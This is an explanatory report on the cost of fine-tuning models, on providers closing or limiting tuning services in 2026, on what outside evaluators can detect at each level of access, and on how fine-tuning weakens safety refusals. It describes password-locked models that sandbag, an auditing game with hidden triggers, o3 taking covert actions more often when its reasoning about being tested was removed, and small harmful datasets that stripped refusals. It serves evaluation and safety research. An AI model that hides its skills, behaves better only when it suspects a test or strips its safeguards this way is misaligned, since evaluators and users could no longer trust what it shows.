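One GPU-hour is plenty for supervised training on 400 letters. Three passes with a LoRA adapter on a model with 7 billion weights take about a minute, so the hour leaves time to try several learning rates. The second row is the cost of GRPO in the experiments by Ziems and colleagues. At 200 letters a day, the hospital would recover that cost in six months without caching and in five years with caching.

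A higher price for the tuned model can eliminate the saving. If it costs 50% more per token, a call to the tuned model costs 0.09 cents, the same as a call to the original model with a cached prompt, so the hospital never recovers the cost of training. But caches expire, and if letters arrive hours apart, the hospital may pay the full price for most of its calls.

The calculation changes if the hospital runs the model itself, because it pays for the GPU whether or not any letters arrive. A rented H100 would cost 72 dollars a day, while sending 200 letters a day to the provider, each with the full uncached prompt, would cost 72 cents. The GPU would be cheaper only above 20,000 letters a day. The hospital could instead rent the GPU for one hour each evening, but an urgent letter might have to wait until then.

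## Who can adapt which models

The break-even figures apply only if someone will sell the hospital a tuned model. With a closed model, the provider decides whether to sell one and can later reverse that decision, as OpenAI did in 2026.

### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It reported that by April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The company added GPT-4o in August 2024. Its announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), now carries a notice dated 8 May 2026 that OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform.

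OpenAI is closing the service in three stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, which would include the hospital. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting them from everyone else.

Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI shuts down the base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family for training on labelled examples, so a customer who trains a model at the last moment will have about eight days to use it. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the family, had an earlier shutdown date of 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen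 Models on October 23* (2026).

OpenAI announced the January shutdown three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. It recommends moving to GPT-6 Luna. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that customers cannot fine-tune that model because OpenAI is adding no new models to the platform while winding it down.

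Sawers also quotes the reasons OpenAI gave developers by email. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. This is plausible for tasks where a model mainly has to learn the output format, but less convincing for tasks that depend on judgement nobody has written down. Only OpenAI has the figures that would show how far demand has fallen.

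Developers objected on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini was wasted, and another disputed that prompting was getting cheaper, citing large price rises with the new models of 2026. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters wrote that a prompt with retrieved documents wasn't enough to keep a personality consistent. Another wanted accurate answers in a specialised profession and had not got them from general models. These few complaints come without test results, but the last two describe the kind of task for which OpenAI's argument is weakest.

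### What the other providers offer

Google, Amazon and Microsoft still tune closed models for customers, though mostly older or smaller ones. The table shows Microsoft's list as of May 2026, with the GPT-5 entry updated at the end of that month. Amazon's list is as of July, and the other two are as of November.

| Provider | Closed language models it lists for tuning | Newer models it sells but does not list for tuning |
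|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers | GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, o4-mini; GPT-5 for approved customers | GPT-5.5 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku; Amazon's own Nova models up to Nova 2 Lite | Claude 5 models |

Anthropic has the largest gap between the models customers can use and the models they can fine-tune. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 among the models on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using models from many developers. The only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Microsoft and Google also sell newer Claude models, but neither lists any of them for fine-tuning.

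In December 2025, Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning, which works much like GRPO, to the methods available on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) advertises average accuracy gains of 66% over base models. This is Amazon's own figure and presumably a relative gain, for example from 45% to 75%.

Google made tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It had released three Gemini 4 models earlier that month, but their long feature lists did not include tuning. Customers must use Google's cloud platform to tune a model. *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains that Google's simpler developer interface has had no tunable model since May 2025.

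Google's customers had already waited anxiously for a successor they could tune. In the thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer described running a commercial service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026. At the time, no Gemini 3 model could be tuned. Google eventually opened a replacement for general use, but it belongs to the faster and cheaper Flash line, so a developer who needs a tuned Pro model may still have to look elsewhere.

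Microsoft sells many of the same models as OpenAI and keeps tuned versions running for longer. Under its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft will run tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts its versions down. Existing customers can continue training until at least April 2027. New customers can't start training after the base model retires, which for GPT-4.1 was due in October 2026, so the hospital probably can't tune it through Microsoft either.

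A customer cannot simply move a fine-tuned GPT-4o from OpenAI to Microsoft, even if both providers started from the same base model. When Microsoft extended its service, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) told customers to bring their training data and tune again. The customer owns the labelled examples but cannot take the altered weights, which the provider holds.

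According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, customers pay by the hour to host a tuned model, whether or not they use it. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without a call but keeps the tuned model, which the customer can deploy again. The hospital's 200 letters a day would keep the deployment active, but the hourly charge could easily exceed what the hospital saves on shorter prompts.

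Some access depends on approval or negotiation. At the end of May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" general availability, so customers still need permission. OpenAI has run a custom models programme for individual customers and may sell dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. A large customer with a sales contact is much more likely to get such terms than a hospital with 400 letters.

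### Training open-weight models

Anyone without access to the closed services can train an open-weight model, either through a hosted interface such as Tinker or on rented or owned hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* competes with Tinker in training open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

Hosted training makes the most difference for very large models. Storing the first Inkling model's 975 billion weights at 16 bits takes at least 25 H100s. At an assumed $3 an hour each, they cost $75 an hour before any training starts. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser would need at least 195 H100s, or $585 an hour. A hosted service can load the model once and train small adapters on it for many customers.

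Adapters are enough for most such customers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that LoRA works well in supervised training as long as the adapter has at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. Even with a sentence of explanation after each label, the hospital's answers would have far fewer tokens than the adapter has parameters.

The hospital would still depend on the hosting company during training, but it could then download the adapter and run it with the public base model on its own machines or another company's servers. A customer of OpenAI's service could not do this.

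### How far open models trail closed ones

How much capability a user gives up by moving to open weights depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI study, from November 2024, had put the lag at about a year. The two studies used different methods, so the gap didn't necessarily shrink by nine months. Both also predate the current models, and public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models whose developers trained them with those tests in mind.

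Even if open models trail the best closed models by a year, the longer estimate, they are still a strong option for anyone who needs to change the weights. An open model with that lag in December 2026 would match the best closed models of December 2025. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku are older, dating from April 2025 and March 2024, so a recent open model would probably be a more capable starting point for tuning than either. Among the closed models in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash is the most likely exception because it is much newer.

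Someone who would otherwise prompt the best closed model gives up more by switching to an open one. A lag of a few months could matter for hard reasoning but make very little difference for sorting letters. Fine-tuning can also make up the difference, as it did for the Gemma 2 models that Bornschein and colleagues trained.

### How long an adaptation lasts

A prompt is text, so its owner can send it to any model, but it may not work equally well on all of them. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with prompts they had optimised for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The five tasks were making causal judgements, recognising shapes from drawing commands, answering questions about a table of penguins, rating the similarity of biomedical sentences (Biosses), and deciding whether one text follows from another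 (CB).

Two methods were then used to optimise the prompts again on GPT-4o. PromptAgent, an existing optimiser, rewrites the prompt based on its failures. TRAS, the paper's own method, also asks a model which parts of the prompt led to correct answers and tells the optimiser to keep them. The table gives percentage accuracy on GPT-4o, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Default prompt | Moved prompt | Default, then PromptAgent | Moved, then PromptAgent | Moved, then TRAS |
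|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 71.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Shapes | 54.8 | 58.2 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 84.5 |
| Penguins | 92.9 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| Biosses | 69.9 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| CB | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 87.5 |

The moved prompts beat the default ones on every task, but only by 1.0 to 3.4 points. On Biosses, PromptAgent had gained 37 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and TRAS 45, while the moved prompt gained 2 on GPT-4o. Most of the advantage disappeared because GPT-4o scored far higher with the default prompt, 69.9% against 25.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o could still improve a lot, since TRAS reached 88.3%. An old prompt can therefore beat the default prompt on a new model and still miss most of the improvement from a fresh search.

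PromptAgent did worse starting from the moved prompt than from the default prompt on four of the five tasks, and on three tasks it made the moved prompt worse. Davari and colleagues call this instruction loss, because the optimiser deletes useful instructions while correcting failures. TRAS avoided the problem, but they didn't try it on GPT-4o from the default prompt, so it is unclear how much the moved prompt contributed to its success. A user changing models could run the search from both prompts and keep whichever result does better on a validation set.

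Prompts sometimes transfer better than this. GEPA's prompts did when moved from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, perhaps because many models can use the same procedure for searching Wikipedia.

An adapter is tied much more closely to its model because it is a correction to that model's weight matrices. The user cannot add it to a new model whose matrices are a different size. Even if the sizes match, the same directions may have a different meaning in the new model, so changes that helped the old model recognize what is "urgent" could do nothing or do harm. The hospital would have to train again and spend more staff time choosing settings and testing the result.

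With a closed model, the provider's schedule determines how soon this work must be repeated. OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring most models but may give only about two weeks for previews. With open weights, the hospital can use the same model and adapter for years and switch only when a better model justifies the work.

The labelled letters will stay useful longer than any prompt or adapter, since the hospital can use them to optimise prompts for any future model, or to train or test it. The hospital should keep its own copies of all this material. OpenAI, for example, has scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, and has told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

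### When access stops without warning

Governments can also interrupt access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts the withdrawal in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). It treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

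If the hospital had relied on one of the withdrawn models, it would have received about 3,800 letters during the 19 days the model was unavailable. If it had only prompted the model, it could have moved the prompt to another provider the same day and checked the results on its 100 test letters. A hospital that had tuned a closed model would have had to fall back on an untuned one. A hospital that ran downloaded weights on its own machines could have carried on as before, though export controls might still affect which models developers publish in future.

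### Who gains and who loses

After 14 January 2027, academic researchers will no longer be able to rerun GEPA's tests on GPT-4.1 Mini or Singh's on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's standard interface. Studies of how fine-tuning changes OpenAI's models will also end, except where OpenAI or Microsoft makes special arrangements. Open-weight models suit researchers better because other groups can download the same weights and examine them directly, but findings from them may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

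Small firms had the most to gain from a service that needed only a file of examples. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, as saying that a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition are training models more than ever, with specialist teams and their own GPUs. Everyone else has turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for that work. For a firm whose task fits in a prompt, this saves money and trouble. A firm that needs to change the weights now has to understand learning rates and adapters, or pay somebody who does.

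Speakers of languages that the models serve poorly may depend more on fine-tuning than others do. In-context learning could work poorly on text in a rare language, as it did on the unfamiliar tokens in Ghosh and colleagues' invented grammars. There is little evidence from actual services. In a reply to Austin's *Request*, a forum post asking for access to Gemini 3.1 tuning, a developer who ran a Korean document-editing service on tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro expected a "painful process" of moving to another platform. Korean has far more text online than most languages, so developers of such services for smaller languages are likely to have fewer alternatives.

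Organisations whose data may not leave their premises gain most from open weights, because they can only adapt models they can download. Microsoft can guarantee that training stays within a chosen region, though not with its cheaper options, and Google runs its tuning jobs for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the United States or the European Union. Either arrangement might satisfy a rule about where patient data may go, but not a requirement that a hospital keep its letters in the building.

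## What evaluators can find at each level of access

The hospital needs one method that works well enough, but an evaluator, who tests whether a model could do harm, has to ask whether any method would work. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about breaking into a computer network, a user with a better prompt or a few training examples might still get a useful one.

### Why a low score proves little

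Let $s(\theta, p)$ be the score on some test of a model with weights $\theta$ and prompt $p$. Then

$$\max_{p \in T} s(\theta, p) \;\le\; \max_{p}\, s(\theta, p) \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in F,\; p} s(\theta', p)$$

where $T$ is the set of prompts the evaluator tried, and $F$ contains the original weights and all the weights that a given amount of fine-tuning could produce. A test by prompting measures the first quantity. The second is what the best possible prompt would achieve, and the third is what somebody who can also fine-tune could achieve. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the other two. More prompts can raise the bound, but the evaluator never knows whether a better prompt exists. (As in prompt optimisation, the winning prompt needs a retest on new questions, in case its score was luck.)

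The capabilities that matter for misuse depend on the access potential misusers have. If users can only prompt the model, evaluators need to measure what prompting can elicit. If the provider sells fine-tuning or publishes the weights, evaluators need to measure what fine-tuning can elicit.

Both maxima need a restriction, because a prompt can contain the skill the test is meant to measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a capability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not.

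Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a high score after training does not prove that the original model had the skill. The number of examples helps to show whether it did. A single worked answer contains far too little information to teach chemistry, so if it raises the score sharply, the model almost certainly knew the chemistry already. If the same gain takes 100,000 answers, the model may have learned the chemistry during training.

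A high score is good evidence of a skill at any level of access, provided the test questions were not in the training data. A low score means different things at different levels:

| Access | What a low score shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | No prompt in the test brought out the skill | A better prompt, a filter, or deliberate underperformance |
| Output probabilities | The right answers were improbable too | Training that lowered those probabilities without removing the skill |
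| Fine-tuning | Correct demonstrations did not bring out the skill | Poor demonstrations or badly chosen settings |
| Activations and gradients | Searches inside the model found no sign of the skill | Tools that missed it |
| Training records | The data and the developer's own tests give no reason to expect the skill | A skill that nobody planned or tested for |

### Skills behind a password

To find out how well fine-tuning reveals hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B's poor answers in programming. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

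In programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, and the model can easily memorise it, so each example reveals much less about how the model should behave than a demonstration in the other tasks.

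The demonstrations had to be good. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the tuned models outperformed it but often stayed far below the level of skill they were hiding, no matter how many they received. This could become a serious problem for evaluators if a model hides a skill that no person or other model can demonstrate well.

An evaluator without good demonstrations can still train the model by rewarding right answers. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject, and so seldom produced a right answer to reward. GRPO has the same difficulty when every attempt in a group fails.

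These experiments are better evidence about fine-tuning than about prompting, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to protect the locked skills against clever prompts. The locks may also have been unusually easy to undo. In a small test with invented functions, models that had the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also uses password-locked models to study elicitation.

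### An auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder version of the experiment as a game between two opposing teams of three or four people (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The red team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The blue team had to work out which.

Two of the five were sandbagging. Cedar, made from Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless given a password first. Oak, made from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was the indentation of the tool list in the prompt. It did badly with the usual four spaces and well with two.

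The other three models were honest but looked suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched between languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look like a large one.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on correct answers written by Claude Opus 4.1, up to 16 per test. The table gives the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

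| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

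Cedar was hard to catch because its wrong answers looked like the real mistakes of a smaller, weaker model. The red team had trained Cedar to match that model's probabilities as well as its words, so grey-box access might not have helped much. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by eight points, which correctly made the blue team suspicious, but the team also suspected all three honest models. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. They also gave false alarms, as the red team had hoped when it chose the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

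Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test exposed Cedar. The blue team had no time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration restored the full performance of both models.

Training also raised the scores of some honest models, such as Baobab on difficult science questions. An evaluator trying to catch models that hide their skills could mistake such a rise for a sign of concealment. That mistake matters much less to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could become. If one demonstration raises the score, a user with the same access could raise it too, whatever the reason it was low before.

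The demonstrations had to come from the task on which the model was sandbagging, however. Training on other tasks did not restore its performance, and neither did training it not to refuse requests. Earlier, Greenblatt and colleagues also had little success with problems from outside the locked subjects. An evaluator who suspects a hidden skill in virology, for example, therefore needs correct virology answers, and producing them may require scarce experts and create dangerous material.

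The game involved only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. The red team had trained them directly to underperform. A model that underperforms because of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because its chain of thought could reveal the plan, or harder, because it might resist training meant to restore its performance. One demonstration may not be enough for such a model.

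### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Such searches find strings of apparent nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to type. Auditors can also alter the activations directly, which may reveal failures that are hard to trigger through any input.

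Evaluators who can see a model's activations can also look for information inside it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can compare the answers given to users who call themselves liberal or conservative, but can't try every conversation. If classifiers can't tell from the activations which politics the user stated, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to them, though not proof, because the classifiers may have missed a pattern that the model uses.

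Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results. Training code can save an outside team weeks of searching for good fine-tuning settings. Auditors who can see the data can find harmful material that no one had noticed, as when researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training set.

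Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box testing, and regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Testing produces evidence about what the system does, while training data or code may not be clearly connected to its behaviour. It also protects the developer's trade secrets, costs less than deeper inspection, and can be done before release and on hypothetical cases. The same test can be used on different systems, and on a new version of the same system after the developer changes the training method.

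They concede that such tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors sometimes also need output probabilities or other information. But they think auditors often don't need full access to the training process.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. An auditor can tell from a tool's outputs whether it recommends men more often than women. But an auditor checking whether a model has a dangerous skill that nobody has yet brought out needs to know about outputs they have not seen.

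Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which one side has to overturn a starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a model is harmless, one clear example of harm from a black-box test can overturn that presumption. If the law presumes that the model is dangerous until the developer shows otherwise, a low score after prompting is seldom enough, because too many other things could explain the score.

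### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also measure how often a model misbehaves, but a model can distort the result by behaving better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. Removing passages of the model's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions against its instructions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow evaluators to edit a model's reasoning in this way.

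Examining a model's activations can sometimes reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. In 0.8% of cases in tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Its activations showed signs of this suspicion in another 6.5% of all cases, where it wrote nothing about it. The true rates are uncertain because the tools that interpret activations also make mistakes.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and should also have access to activations. Apollo runs such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in wider access, but the o3 experiment supports its conclusion.

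### What outside evaluators get in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such access is meant to let evaluators follow a model during training and talk to the people who build it. It could include fine-tuning, since Anthropic's own staff can train models, but this isn't clear from the phrase "employee-like access".

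OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company gives them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. It lists model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff, but not fine-tuning.

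METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can generate text from relevant checkpoints and run elicitation experiments, but none of the terms Mowshowitz quotes cover training the checkpoints. Goodfire examines the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to checkpoints, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

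Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has published its terms in more detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, some internal tests and many transcripts. These terms do not include fine-tuning either. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

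Much of this goes well beyond black-box access. An evaluator who can read the reasoning and training records may find a problem that no test would have triggered. But if OpenAI's assessors can't fine-tune the model, they can't use the method that worked best in the auditing game. They might still detect sandbagging in other ways, such as by comparing checkpoints from before and after the model began to underperform, which the blue team couldn't do.

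Apollo Research says OpenAI narrowed an AI safety pilot by limiting access, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

### Leaks, secrets and dependence

Developers have good reasons to be careful about the access they give. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, and details of its training could help a competitor. An interface can also reveal the weights without returning them directly. For example, an auditor might be able to see the activations $a$ that enter a layer and the product $Wa$ that comes out, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. If the layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, 4,096 such pairs with linearly independent activations are enough to calculate every entry of $W$.

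One remedy, which Bucknall and Trager developed in 2023, is a research interface that runs an auditor's tests on the developer's servers and limits what it returns. Casper and colleagues describe another version, in which auditors write their tests on a mock model they can fully access, and the developer then runs those tests on the real model. Fine-tuning is one of the easier kinds of access to provide this way, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Tinker have shown.

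If auditors need unrestricted access, they can work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and laws can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may pose less risk of leaks than employees, whom rival developers regularly try to hire.

Secure access does not make the evaluator independent. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work there and can ask for redactions. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results for such models. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before METR's new access began, makes the broader criticism that METR has close social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic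 can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR has nevertheless publicly criticised a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This is some evidence of independent judgement, though Anthropic chose which material to share.

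Deeper access can also leave the public with conclusions it can't check. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

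A law could make access less dependent on the developer's goodwill. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already describes adequate access for a company's own evaluators, including the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators equivalent access unless the company can show they don't need it. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies and who pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them.

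### Comparing results

Suppose one evaluator reports that model A scored 40% on a test of hacking skills, and another reports that model B scored 50%. If the first evaluator could only prompt its model and the second could fine-tune, model A may well be more capable. The rules of the auditing game required each sandbagging model to score at least ten points higher on some test when given its password, so differences in access could easily account for a gap of this size.

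The same problem affects comparisons over time. If evaluators can fine-tune a developer's new model but had only text access to the last one, part of any rise in the score may come from the better test. They could measure that part by testing the new model both ways or by fine-tuning the old one.

Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. For an elicitation test, a reader would also need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether filters were active, and how many demonstrations they used. The time available matters too, since the blue team had all the access it needed to catch Oak but ran out of time.

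## Safety when the provider keeps the weights

Evaluation results apply only to the model tested. When a customer fine-tunes that model, the provider then runs a different one, which may answer requests the original refused.

### Which safeguards survive fine-tuning

If customers can only prompt, the provider has five main safeguards. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, usually with example answers and then with reinforcement learning based on people's preferences. Filters check the text that enters and leaves the model. The provider can review usage records to find misuse that no single request would show. It can also ban accounts or withdraw a model, and OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its usual notice period when safety requires it.

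| Safeguard | Customers can only prompt | Customers can also submit training data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Customers cannot change it | Fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Filters on input and output | Back up the model's own refusals | Still work, but may have to catch much more |
| Usage records | Cover prompts and answers | Also cover the training file |
| Account bans | Work | Work |
| Withdrawal | Affects every user of the model | Can also target one customer's tuned model |

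Safety training is the only one of the five that is stored in the weights, so it is the only one that a customer's data can damage directly. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider does the expensive safety training once and then briefly fine-tunes the model on the customer's file, typically with LoRA. The provider doesn't repeat the safety training afterwards, so in effect it assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

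### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and on the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat. The test set had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the developers' own policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

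| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data, but it still raised the rate at least fivefold. Malware and fraud were among the categories where safety declined most. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also increased the damage, so a customer who chose these settings carelessly could make the model less safe.

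Output filters have to make up for the refusals a model loses in fine-tuning. Based on the Alpaca figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a filter that catches 90% of harmful answers would let one through for about every 180 harmful requests before fine-tuning, and one for every 31 afterwards.

One plausible reason harmless examples have this effect is that almost all of them show a request followed by a willing answer. *DataShield* (2026) found that tuned models can still recognise harmful prompts but have become more compliant in general, so they seem to act on that recognition less often.

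Fine-tuning can also make newer models stop refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised a Llama 3 model's compliance with harmful requests to 75.4%. Compliance in another version, given extra safety training, apparently on 10,000 examples, rose from 0% to 59.6%. Two other skills the models had learned in training declined far less, so the refusals were unusually fragile.

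Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much smaller losses in safety. They trained LoRA adapters for four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets, and tested the tuned models on 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes over the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, both 8B models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average.

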